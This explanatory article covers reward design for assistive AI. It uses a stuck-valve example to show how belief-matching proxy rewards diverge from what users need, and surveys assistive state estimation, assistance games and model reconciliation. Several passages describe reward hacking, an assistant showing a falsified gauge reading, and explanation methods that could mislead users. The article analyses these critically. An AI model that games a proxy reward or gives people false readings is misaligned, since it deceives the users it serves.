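# Reward design for learned assistants: why keeping a user's knowledge in line with the state of a system is hard

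## What the assistant knows and the user does not

A learned assistant is a program that helps a person use or supervise another system, and that learned how to help from data rather than following hand-written rules. Early examples sorted one person's email, and current ones include language models that answer questions or plan household chores on request. The assistant can often draw on far more data about the system than the person can, because it can process every sensor reading and log line while the person glances at a screen between other duties.

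The user may act on beliefs about the system that are out of date, or were never right, while the assistant has the correct information. A natural idea is to train the assistant with a reward for closing that gap. This is hard to do in practice, and most of the difficulty already appears in a case small enough to work out by hand.

### A stuck valve

In this invented example, an operator runs a pump. The valve is stuck, but the operator thinks there is only a 20 percent chance of that. One of eight backup units is active, and the operator thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Running the pump with a stuck valve costs 100 (in thousands of dollars, say). Shutting down costs 30 whether or not the valve is stuck, and running with a working valve costs nothing. An assistant wired to the sensors knows that the valve is stuck and which backup unit is active, and it can send the operator one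 message at a time.

The *system state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, whether or not anyone knows them. In this example, the valve is stuck and, say, unit 5 is active. There are sixteen possible states because the valve has two conditions and any one of eight units can be active. The *user's belief* is the set of probabilities the operator assigns to these states. If the operator gives a stuck valve a probability of 0.2 and unit 5 a probability of 1/8, and treats the two as independent, the true state gets 0.2 × 1/8, or 2.5 percent. The assistant also has a belief, and saying that it "knows" the state means only that it assigns all its probability to the true state. A real assistant with noisy sensors would seldom be so certain.

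The operator's arithmetic is correct. At a 20 percent chance that the valve is stuck, running the pump has an expected loss of 20, which is less than the certain loss of 30 from a shutdown. A sensible operator therefore keeps the pump running and loses 100, because the valve is in fact stuck. The operator would shut the pump down only if they put the chance of a stuck valve above 30 percent.

The general name for this is *partial observability*, which means that an agent (anything that chooses actions) sees only some of the facts that determine what happens. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) lays out the standard mathematics. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a *reward*, a number attached to each such step. A *policy* gives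 the probability of each action in each state, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest average total reward. In the partially observable version (POMDP), the agent can't see the state and gets only observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. It then has to act on a belief about the state, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy by trial and error rather than from an analytical solution to the process. It acts, receives an observation and a reward, and adjusts its policy so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward is therefore the designer's main way of specifying what the program should do.

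At the pump, partial observability affects both the operator, who cannot see the valve, and the assistant, which cannot observe the operator's belief of 20 percent. Gori and colleagues treat a user's expertise, fatigue and other mental conditions as hidden states because these conditions affect what happens next and no sensor measures them.

### Measuring the gap

To reward an assistant for closing the gap between two beliefs, a designer needs a number for the gap. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Write p for the assistant's belief and q for the user's:

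$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The sum runs over all possible states s, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. The divergence is zero when the two beliefs agree and positive otherwise. When the assistant is certain, p is 1 for the true state and 0 for every other state, so only the true state's term remains. The gap is then minus the logarithm of the probability the user assigns to the true state. For the valve, this is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. For the backup unit, it is −log₂ (1/8), or 3 bits. Because the operator treats the two as independent, the total gap is 2.32 + 3 = 5.32 bits.

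The order of p and q matters. If they were swapped, the gap at the pump would be infinite, because the operator gives some probability to states that the assistant has ruled out. In the order used here, the gap grows as the user gives less probability to states the assistant considers likely, which is closer to what a designer means by an uninformed user.

A *belief-matching reward* rises as the user's belief gets closer to the assistant's. Assistive state estimation, which alters what users observe to move their beliefs toward the assistant's, is based on this idea. But the reward formula includes neither the 100 nor the 30, the numbers the pump's owner cares about.

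### Why designers settle for proxies

The owner wants small losses over many years and an operator who isn't worn out by messages. This is hard to train on because valves seldom stick, and when one does, the loss also depends on what the operator decides after reading the assistant's message. A gap in bits can be scored after every message, provided someone can estimate the operator's belief. This score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that the assistant learns to raise in place of what the designer wants.

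Proxies are common in this field, mostly because developers can optimise only what they can measure. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work on assistance games is discussed below, made this point about AI developers in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, and said that they end up with shallow measures of value as a result. Gori and colleagues give two examples from interface research: recommendation systems that maximise clicks, and adaptive interfaces that minimise the time a task takes.

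*Reward misspecification* is a difference, large enough to change behaviour, between the reward as written or learned and what the designer or user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the standard example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The amount of dirt collected is a good sign of a clean floor until someone optimises for it. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory course text, treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The text distinguishes misspecification from reward hacking, in which a program exploits a loophole to collect reward without doing the job. Hacking can happen even under a correct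 reward if the software that computes it has a bug.

The failure at the pump would be much less dramatic than a robot spilling dirt. An assistant trained to close the gap in bits has reason to report the backup unit before the valve, because the first report closes 3 bits of the gap and the second only 2.32. The message would be true and the operator would learn from it, but the pump would keep running with a stuck valve.

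### From filtering to inferring what is wanted

The worry that machines can inform people too much is older than learned assistants. Herbert Simon raised it in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), a talk about organisations and their computers. In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he starts from the premise that information uses up its recipients' attention, so most of the burden falls on them. A new computer or department therefore relieves an organisation only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks".

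Simon's best example is a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) relates that the office bought much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could cope with the larger volume. Simon wanted designers to start by asking how much information a system lets people do without, which he calls the crucial question in a passage quoted in *Information and Attention*. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, a discussant at the same session, pointed out that attention is a chain of operations: a person has to notice something, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. On that account, the seconds an operator spends reading a message are only the first part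 of the attention it requires.

A machine still needs a way to work out what a particular person can do without. In the early 1990s, researchers on *interface agents*, programs that act as a personal assistant inside an application such as mail or a calendar, tried to have the machine learn this. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two existing ways to build such an agent. The user could write its rules, which takes insight and upkeep that most users won't supply. Or an engineer could load it with knowledge of the application and of users in general, which takes a lot of work and leaves the agent unable to adapt to one person's habits. The paper's own agent started with almost no knowledge and learned by watching the user. It stored each situation together with the action the user took, predicted the action for a new situation from the nearest stored ones, and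 computed its confidence in the prediction. If the confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action, and if it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking. The user set both thresholds for each type of action, and could require more confidence before the agent did anything hard to undo.

Interface agents had mixed results. Middleton's review, *Interface agents*, reports that users of Open Sesame!, which offered to automate repetitive tasks, followed 2 of its 129 suggestions. Coach, a help system for the programming language LISP, also gave unrequested advice, and students' performance improved. Coach responded to users' mistakes, which may explain the difference, but the comparison is loose because, as Middleton warns, the user trials followed no consistent method. In the same decade, the Vista display system instead chose which information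 to show based on its value for the decision at hand.

Agents like Maes and Kozierok's are limited because they learn to do what the user does. In the pump example, the operator keeps the pump running, so the agent would learn to keep it running too.

With ordinary software, a person tells the machine what to do. With reinforcement learning, a person specifies the goal and the machine works out the steps. With *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine also infers the goal, as a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with using this method to build assistants. A robot that adopts the reward it infers from watching someone get coffee will try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The more serious problem is that the method assumes the person acts as well as possible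 and as if no robot were there. People who know that a learner is watching often teach it, which makes their behaviour look inefficient.

The assumption fails for a different reason in the pump example, where the operator is acting sensibly on a wrong belief. A program that treated this behaviour as optimal for the true state would infer that the operator considers a shutdown worse than a loss of 100.

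Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a game between a human and a robot in place of one-way observation. The two share a reward function with a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ at the start, but both see the state of the world and each other's actions. This is the simplest kind of *assistance game*, a model in which a human and an assistant share a reward that only the human knows at the start. Both score higher if the robot learns θ, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it.

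In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two, worth 1.02. A robot that reads this choice as a strong preference then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person has given up 0.02 in immediate value to gain 4.1 from the robot's production. They also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single-agent POMDP, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its own belief about θ.

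*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The algorithms guarantee performance that approaches a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best joint policy's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. This worst-case limit holds even though the two players want exactly the same thing, because the difficulty lies in communicating private information.

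In the pump example, the roles in the original game are reversed. The assistant has the private information, and the two losses make clear what the operator wants. In the original game both players see the state of the world, so the robot never has a fact to report. Gori and colleagues use a more general model in which the assistant can have something to report, since it can anticipate that a user who lacks a crucial piece of information will choose badly. They define the best assistance as the policy that maximises the user's expected total reward, and they note that the assistant usually has no direct access to that reward. Under this definition, narrowing the gap between beliefs matters only to the extent that it increases the user's reward.

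### Three questions at the pump

The message that closes more of the knowledge gap may be less useful to the operator. Telling the operator about the backup unit closes 3 bits but does not change their decision, while telling them about the valve closes 2.32 bits and reduces the loss from 100 to 30. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of assistants that choose which questions to ask a user by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. This measure ignores task reward, so a question can score well and still be irrelevant to the task.

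The assistant needs a reason to stop sending messages. After the valve message, the operator shuts the pump down, and 3 bits of the gap remain. A reward that counts only bits still favours another message. But each message takes the operator's time, attention and effort, together called the *cognitive cost*, and someone has to decide how large that cost is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a cost for reading questions and writing answers from the shared reward, and let the user set its size.

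The figure of 2.32 bits and the value of the valve message both depend on the operator giving the stuck valve a probability of 20 percent, which the assistant has to estimate. An operator who gave it 40 percent would have shut down already, and the same message would save nothing. To make the estimate, the assistant needs a *user model*, an estimate of how the operator forms beliefs and chooses actions, but it has little evidence to build one from. It can see that the pump is still running. If the operator weighs the losses as stated, that fits any probability below 30 percent, so the gap on the valve could be anything above 1.74 bits.

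## Rewarding the match between the user's beliefs and the assistant's

In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) built an assistant based on belief matching and tested it with people. Their method, *assistive state estimation*, is for tasks in which a person gets too little information, gets it late or misreads it, such as flying a robot by remote control or walking through a building with impaired sight. The assistant can't change the person's beliefs directly, but it can change what they see or hear. At each step, it presents the observation it expects to leave them with the most accurate belief.

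The assistant calculates the belief-matching reward for each observation it could show and shows the one with the highest reward, rather than learning this choice by trial and error. This makes the method a fairly clean test of the reward itself, since there is no policy training that could fail.

### Choosing an observation

Each step begins with a real observation from the environment, which goes to the assistant. The assistant updates its own belief by Bayes' rule: it takes its previous belief, works out where the user's last action probably led, and shifts weight towards the states in which the new observation is likely. It then goes through the observations it could show, predicts the user's belief after each, and shows the one that brings the two beliefs closest:

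$$\tilde o_t=\arg\min_{\tilde o\in\Omega} D\Big(b(s_t\mid o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})\,\Big\|\,\hat b_H(s_t\mid \tilde o_{0:t-1},\tilde o,a_{0:t-1})\Big)$$

D is the KL divergence from the pump example, and Ω is the set of observations the assistant can choose from. The assistant's own belief, b, depends on the real observations o and the user's actions a. The assistant's prediction of the user's belief, b̂, depends on the observations õ that the user has actually seen. Only b̂ changes during the search.

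Suppose a blind visitor is equally likely to be at any of eight spots in a house, and the assistant can tell from a camera which one it is. It can name one visible object at a time. The piano is visible only from the visitor's true spot, the lamp from three spots, and the plant and the clock from four spots each, always including the true one. The gap between the visitor's beliefs and the assistant's starts at 3 bits. Naming the piano closes it, naming the lamp leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and naming the plant or the clock leaves 2, so the assistant names the piano. But if the visitor doesn't know where the piano is, hearing about it leaves the gap at 3 bits. The lamp is then the best choice, and the assistant will choose it only if its user model records that the visitor doesn't know where the piano is.

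Video images are harder to search one by one than eight spots, so Reddy and colleagues used a neural network that turns the history of observations into a list of numbers representing the state. They treated each belief as a bell curve of fixed width centred on that point. The divergence between two such curves depends only on the distance between their centres, so in these tasks the reward measures whether the user's best guess is right, not how sure the user is.

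The formula doesn't include the user's goal. Whether the visitor is looking for the kitchen or the front door, knowing where they are helps them choose the route themselves. By contrast, a method that Bühler and Weisswange published in the same year picks messages that lead the user to the best action, and for that it needs the user's reward while it is helping. Reddy and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating an accurate belief as useful for any task. The drawback, as in the pump example, is that the reward doesn't account for how useful each fact is.

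### Learning how the user reads observations

The piano shows how much depends on the user model. Its adjustable parameters, θ, can be as simple as one number for how much the user makes of a certain kind of object, or as complicated as the weights of a neural network. To set them, the assistant looks at the user's past actions and assumes that the user acted well given what they believed:

$$p_\theta(a_t)=\sum_s \pi(a_t\mid s)\,b_\theta(s)$$

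Here π is a near-optimal policy for the task, and b_θ(s) is the probability that a user with parameters θ would assign to state s at that moment. The assistant chooses the θ that makes the user's actions most probable. If visitors keep turning the wrong way after hearing about the piano, the best-fitting θ will describe a user who doesn't know where it is.

The assistant has to know the task to compute π, so when an episode (one attempt at the task) ends, it asks the user what they were trying to do. It has to ask because actions alone don't separate a false belief from an unusual goal. It then adds the episode to its stored data, refits θ on all of the data, and begins the next episode with the new model. The assistant needs goals only for episodes that are over.

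The operator at the pump gives a stuck valve a probability of 20 percent and always keeps the pump running. The formula for actions predicts that people mix their actions in proportion to their beliefs, so this operator should shut the pump down about 20 percent of the time. An assistant that used the formula and watched the pump run day after day would wrongly conclude that the operator gives a stuck valve almost no probability. This mistake would make the gap on the valve look larger than the gap on the backup unit, so the assistant would send the more useful message first, but for a reason unrelated to the consequences of a stuck valve.

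### Four tasks with twelve people

Twelve people, with an average age of 25, each did four tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the user model by hand for two of the tasks, and the assistant had to learn it for the other two.

In the digit task, participants had to recognise a handwritten digit from an image that appeared one row of pixels at a time. The assistant saw the whole image and decided which of the 28 rows to reveal next. Its user model was a copy of its own network, limited to one row per step. Each participant saw 25 digits and guessed after every row, for a total of 700 guesses. The assistant tended to reveal rows near the middle and rows with a lot of ink, and participants recognised digits much sooner than when the rows appeared from top to bottom. Average accuracy was only slightly higher than with rows in random order (74.2 percent compared with 71.7 percent).

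The difference from random rows was statistically significant, F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < .01. An F value compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, and the second number in the brackets reflects the number of data points, here thousands of single guesses. But 28 successive guesses by one person about one image are hardly independent, so the result is probably less firm than the test makes it look.

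The driving task was a racing game with a faulty video feed. The picture ran normally for five steps and then froze for five, or about a quarter of a second. The assistant received the same faulty video as the driver, but it also had a learned model of how the car moves. It combined this model with the driver's latest steering to generate a picture of where the car probably was. Under the user model, drivers steer as if every picture were current, even though real drivers can see when one isn't. Drivers scored much higher with the generated pictures, F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < .001. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75, still just below the neutral midpoint.

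More worryingly, drivers' agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25 in the driving task. Drivers who see a frozen picture know they are missing something, but a smooth, plausible prediction gives them less warning. In simulations with longer delays, the predictions became less accurate and the simulated drivers' scores fell, though they stayed above the scores without help. Because the beliefs had a fixed width, the assistant had no incentive to show the driver how uncertain a prediction was.

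In the navigation task, participants moved around a grid of 25 squares while a text display named one object in front of them at each step. They had to work out their position and heading from a map of the objects. Reddy and colleagues deliberately left 26 of the 78 objects off the map, each of which stood in only one place. Of the 52 objects on the map, 26 stood in only one place and 26 stood in several. The user model had a single parameter, between 0 and 1, for how much participants inferred from the missing objects, and its true value was 0.

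An assistant that kept this parameter at 1 often named unique objects that participants couldn't locate. Participants rated its guidance 5.50 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 6.00 for no assistant, a difference that was not significant. The assistant that fitted the parameter found the right value and named only objects that were both unique and on the map. With this assistant, participants reached the goal faster than without help, F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < .01, and the helpfulness rating rose to 6.92. The benefit of the reward therefore depended on having the right user model. The learning problem was very easy, though, because the assistant had to learn only one number, which was the same for everyone. Even so, Reddy and colleagues had to pool data across participants because one person's episodes were too noisy to estimate it.

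Players of the lunar lander game use two thrusters to keep a spacecraft level as it descends, and they tend to land at an unsafe angle. Reddy and colleagues suspected that players underestimate small tilts and correct them too late. The assistant could only rotate a tilt indicator, which was shown separately from the craft. It fitted a curve for how each player read the indicator and applied the curve in reverse, so if a player read tilts as smaller than they were, it showed larger ones. It ended up exaggerating the tilt by a different amount for each player, and the craft's average tilt fell, F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < .05. Players reported that they could tell more easily when the craft was tilted (6.33 with the assistant, 5.67 without), but their ratings of whether they could straighten it in time barely changed (4.58 with, 4.42 without).

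### Did the beliefs improve?

Researchers cannot observe a player's beliefs directly, so none of the four studies shows whether the participants' beliefs became more accurate. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this and used simulated users to check. In the main simulation, a user with impaired sight had to find a goal on one floor of a scanned house, with 1,640 combinations of position and heading and 34 kinds of object. The user could take in only one object at a time, and the assistant took this limit into account. Without help, the user heard about a random visible object, which was often a wall or a floor. The assistant tended to describe objects such as showers and gym equipment, which are visible from few places.

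The simulated user reached the goal in every episode with the assistant and in 73 percent of episodes without it, and the average number of steps fell from 71 to 39. The average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the user assigned to the true state, rose from −1.70 to −0.72. If these are natural logarithms, the gap fell from about 2.5 bits to about 1 bit, and the typical probability assigned to the true state rose from 18 to 49 percent. This is good evidence that the procedure closes the gap when the user model is exactly right, but weak evidence that it would do so for people, because the assistant has no exact model of how they form beliefs.

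The better scores in the human studies have other possible explanations. A smoother video may be easier to steer by. In the lander game, Reddy and colleagues assumed that players fire one thruster if the craft leans left and the other if it leans right, regardless of the size of the tilt. A player mostly needs to notice which way a slight tilt goes, and a magnified indicator helps with that whether or not the player estimates the angle accurately.

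Practice could also explain some of the improvement in two of the tasks. The navigation assistant learned from data collected in the other conditions, so every participant used it last. The lander players always played without help first. Reddy and colleagues plotted performance by episode and found that it stayed roughly flat until the assistant was introduced, then improved sharply. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, although a plot based on twelve people isn't conclusive.

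The rule for choosing observations has its own weakness. It is greedy, so it minimises the gap at the end of the current step and ignores later steps. Suppose the assistant has time to name two objects to the visitor who doesn't know about the piano. The visitor is at spot 1. The lamp is visible from spots 1, 2 and 3, the plant from 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the clock from 1, 3, 6 and 7. The greedy assistant names the lamp first because that leaves the fewest possible spots, but two remain whichever object it names next. Naming the plant and then the clock would have left only spot 1.

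The assistant also doesn't account for the effort a message demands of the user. Instead, the user model has a fixed limit of one row of pixels or one object per step, and the modeled user ignores anything longer. This keeps the assistant from listing everything in the room. But messages within the limit carry no penalty, so the assistant names an object at every step, even to someone who already knows where they are. This does no harm in a game that needs a picture on the screen anyway, but an operator with other duties would soon find it tiresome.

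### A false gauge and a true belief

The lander assistant shows a tilt that isn't there. The formula allows this because Ω contains every position of the indicator, not only the correct one. When a user interprets observations correctly, the reward alone is enough to keep the assistant honest. If the assistant named an object that the visitor couldn't see from spot 1, the visitor would rule out spot 1 and the gap would become infinite. But if a user misinterprets observations in a predictable way, a false reading can produce a more accurate belief than a true one, and the assistant then earns more reward for showing the false reading.

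Reddy and colleagues defend this by arguing that it is the user's belief that should be accurate. Showing the true angle of 10 degrees does little good if the player reads it as 6. Short of stimulating the brain or training people out of their biases, only the observation can be adjusted. They put "trick" in quotation marks because the player ends up with the correct estimate. This is a reasonable argument for a game, and some ordinary instruments work in a similar way. But in their opening example, a car's side mirror that makes other cars look farther away than they are, the manufacturer engraves a warning and leaves the correction to the driver.

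The argument depends on the user model being right, as a simple version of the lander case shows. Suppose a player reads every tilt as 60 percent of what the indicator shows. For a true tilt of 10 degrees, the assistant sets the indicator to 16.7, and the player reads 10. If the assistant wrongly thinks the player reads 80 percent, it sets the indicator to 12.5 and the player reads 7.5, which is still closer to the true tilt than the 6 they would have read without help. But if the assistant assumes 60 percent for a player who reads the indicator accurately, that player will believe the tilt is 16.7 degrees, when without help they would have correctly believed it was 10.

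The method also assumes that people keep reading observations the same way after the assistant starts changing them. According to Reddy and colleagues, users who adapt tend to do better. That seems plausible when the adaptation is practice, but it is harder to believe about a player who learns that the indicator exaggerates. The player in the example might scale the reading back down to the same 60 percent, which turns 10 degrees into 6 again. After refitting, the assistant would exaggerate more, to about 28 degrees, and the player could discount that as well. The refit would also lag behind the player, because it uses all the stored episodes, including those from before the player found out. Since the amount of exaggeration is fitted to each player and can change after every episode, a player who knows about it still can't calculate the true angle and may reasonably stop trusting the indicator.

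These problems were small in the lander game. Reddy and colleagues blended the craft into the background, so players had little to compare the indicator with, and only one person read each indicator. In a control room, a colleague with a different bias might look at the same gauge, or an investigator might read its log a year later, and a reading tailored to the operator would be wrong for them.

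Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, his thesis, suggests a use to which the objection hardly applies. Brain-computer interfaces, which let patients who have lost motor function control a device, need to send feedback to the patient as well as read signals, for instance as patterns of touch. The assistant could choose these patterns. A buzz on the skin has no accepted meaning that it could violate, whereas a tilt indicator promises to show the tilt. (Economists have a model of inattentive readers in which exaggeration is the best message, which belongs with the question of what users ignore.)

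### Testing the user's mental model directly

A person who relies on an image classifier or another program also needs accurate beliefs about how the program behaves, including where it goes wrong. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) treats explanation as a reinforcement learning problem that aims to produce such beliefs. The state is what the person currently understands about the classifier, an action is an explanation, and the reward is *simulatability*, how well the person can predict the classifier's outputs.

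The researchers trained a neural network to tell apart two similar-looking characters of cursive Japanese, which it did with 85 percent accuracy, and recruited 488 people online for three experiments. The experiments presented the task as sorting "moon" and "sun" symbols. In each of five rounds, participants saw one of eight explanations, each covering one of the four ways a yes-or-no classifier can be right or wrong. The explanations were either saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to the network, or prototypes, which are typical examples. Participants then predicted the network's answer for twelve images, three for each of the four outcomes. The network got half of these images wrong, so a participant who simply recognised the characters could not score well.

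Yeung and colleagues framed the problem as reinforcement learning, but in these experiments they wrote the policies by hand, as rules that looked only one round ahead. Each rule picked the outcome that a participant had predicted worst in the previous round and showed an explanation for it. One version also chose the type of explanation that the participant had rated as more satisfying. For saliency maps, the rules did no better than choosing explanations at random. For prototypes, and for the version that mixed both types, average scores were consistently higher than with random choice. Participants varied widely and the standard errors were large, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

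Yeung and colleagues measured each participant's beliefs with a test, whereas Reddy and colleagues had to infer beliefs from actions. The assistant could use the test score both as its model of the participant and as its reward. This works for paid volunteers who have time to answer twelve questions after every explanation, but it would be unreasonable to ask the same of the pump operator. The test also used the same twelve images every time, so a rising score might reflect better guesses about those images more than a better understanding of the network.

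### Changing as little of the user's model as possible

A similar problem arises in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal. A person watching a robot may have a different model of the task from the robot's, so a sensible plan can look foolish to them. *Model reconciliation* explains the plan by correcting the person's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes the original version, from 2017. The program is given both models and searches through those that lie between them, looking for the smallest set of facts in the person's model that must be changed to the robot's values to make the robot's plan the best available. Those changes form the explanation.

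Model reconciliation has a much weaker target than matching beliefs, because the program stops as soon as the plan makes sense to the person and leaves their other mistakes alone. In the pump example, that would be an improvement. If the assistant shut the pump down itself and the operator asked why, the smallest sufficient correction would be that the valve is stuck, and the assistant wouldn't mention the backup unit. But model reconciliation depends on the machine having already made a decision that the person wants explained. It doesn't help an operator who has yet to decide and doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

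The original version also needs the person's model in a form that a program can search, which is seldom available. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, replaced it with a classifier that predicts people's reactions. Their example is a warehouse robot that carries a box to the dispatch chute and makes an unexpected detour to a station. The box is fragile, and fragile boxes need an inspection there. For each step of the robot's route and each set of messages M, the classifier L̂ gives 1 if a person who has read those messages would find the step understandable and 0 if not. The program then picks the set that minimises

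$$C(M)+\alpha\sum_i\big(1-\hat L(\text{step}_i,M)\big)$$

where C(M) is the cost of the messages and α sets how much each puzzling step counts against that cost. Assistive state estimation has no counterpart to C(M), which gives this program a reason to stop talking.

To train the classifier, Sreedharan and colleagues had 45 online workers watch eight runs of the robot, receive messages in random order and mark the steps they found puzzling. They dropped seven workers who saw nothing odd in the first run, before any message. A simple decision tree predicted the marks of the other 38 with a score of 0.935 in cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test. The score is hard to judge without knowing how many steps people found puzzling, because a tree that labelled every step understandable would be right about every step they left unmarked. The tree's result for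 the detour is more telling. According to the tree, the message that fragile boxes need inspection was enough to explain it, because people could work out that this box must be fragile. A program that compares models fact by fact would also have told them that the box was fragile.

But the classifier tracks only whether people stop being puzzled, and a false message can achieve that too. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require messages to match the facts, and they find its similarity to lying "rather troubling". Chakraborti and colleagues make the same point in their survey. The original version kept every explanation consistent with the robot's true model, and without that restriction the explanations can become whatever users find satisfying. This seems worse than the exaggerated tilt. The lander assistant sends a false reading to produce a true belief, and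 it succeeds if its user model is right. A program that minimises puzzlement is not rewarded for producing true beliefs, so it could leave a new employee satisfied and misinformed. Letting the program choose only true messages could fix this, but the same restriction on Ω would take away the lander assistant's only means of helping.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly still tracks what the user believes but no longer tries to match all of it. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), which is closest to the original aim, describes a robot that watches a person move around a home and estimates where that person thinks things are. In simulation, where the person's belief is known exactly, the estimate was considerably closer to that belief than the belief was to the truth. An assistant needs at least this much accuracy, because otherwise errors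 in its estimate would obscure the gap between belief and truth that it is trying to close. More than a third of the estimation error came from the robot's own mistakes about the home. The robot chose which objects to tell the person about using both semantic reasoning about the objects and the mismatch between its beliefs and the person's.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant for people whose memory or other limits distort their beliefs. At each step it can suggest the best action, remind the person of an important observation they may have forgotten, or do nothing. The assistant that named an object at every step did not have that last option. A reminder corrects the belief with something the person actually saw, so it avoids the problem with the lander's indicator. In this model, an action hint changes what the person does without changing the belief.

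Users' requests can also rest on false beliefs. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for language models, a user sees an error message about a missing software module and asks for help, assuming the package isn't installed. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. An assistant that followed the request literally would act on the user's false belief, and the error would remain. To be useful, the assistant has to notice the mismatch and switch to the right environment.

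The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) departs furthest from belief matching. It tracks the false beliefs of the people around it but stays silent about them unless one gets in the way of what a person is doing. In one scenario, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot says nothing until he fails to find it, then takes the apple from the refrigerator and hands it to him. A reward for matching beliefs would have given the robot an incentive to speak up much earlier, and about many things besides the apple. But to stay silent at the right times, the robot has to work out what David is trying to do while he is doing it, and Reddy and colleagues designed their method to work without that knowledge.

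## Choosing the target: accurate beliefs, good decisions or lasting skill

A robot that points out a user's false belief only when it gets in the user's way is aiming at good decisions rather than accurate beliefs, and these two targets can lead to different messages. A designer might also want users to get better at the job themselves, which can lead to a third message.

To compare the three targets in the pump example, suppose the assistant can also send a five-minute lesson on recognising a stuck valve from the pressure and flow gauges. Reading about the valve or the backup unit takes one minute. The operator acts only after reading everything, and if the valve is stuck, each minute of delay before a shutdown adds 5 to its cost. The valve will stick twice more while the assistant is offline. The operator will spot the fault at once both times if they have had the lesson, and will otherwise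 keep the pump running.

| Message | Gap closed today (bits) | Loss avoided today | Loss avoided in the two later faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 5 is active | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The valve is stuck | 2.32 | 65 | 0 |
| How to recognise a stuck valve | 2.32 | 45 | 140 |

A belief-matching reward ranks the unit number first. It gives the other two messages the same score, because both leave the operator certain that the valve is stuck. A reward for today's decision favours the valve message, which saves 70, less 5 for the minute of reading. If the assistant can send only one message, a reward that covers all three faults favours the lesson, which saves 185 in total.

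If there is time for two messages, the assistant should report the valve now and teach the lesson once the pump is safe. A reward for today's decision would never lead it to teach the lesson, because after the shutdown the lesson comes too late to affect that decision.

### The value of showing one more item

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked out how to score a message by the decision it leads to. They were building Vista, a display system for the flight engineers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. If an engine developed a problem during a critical burn, the engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Searching a cluttered screen for the relevant readings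 delayed the decision.

Write **E** for all the evidence the assistant has, E for the part on the screen, and e for an item it could add. The possible states of the system are H₁, H₂ and so on, and u(A, H) is the *utility* of taking action A in state H, a number for how good the outcome is. Someone who reasons perfectly from the screen chooses

$$A^*(E)=\arg\max_A\sum_j u(A,H_j)\,p(H_j\mid E)$$

The assistant then works out how good this choice is, using everything it knows:

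$$\mathrm{EU}(E)=\sum_j u\big(A^*(E),H_j\big)\,p(H_j\mid \mathbf{E})$$

The *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI) is the improvement from adding the item, EU(E + e) − EU(E). If reading takes no time, the valve message at the pump has an EVRI of 70, and the unit message has an EVRI of zero because it doesn't change what the operator does.

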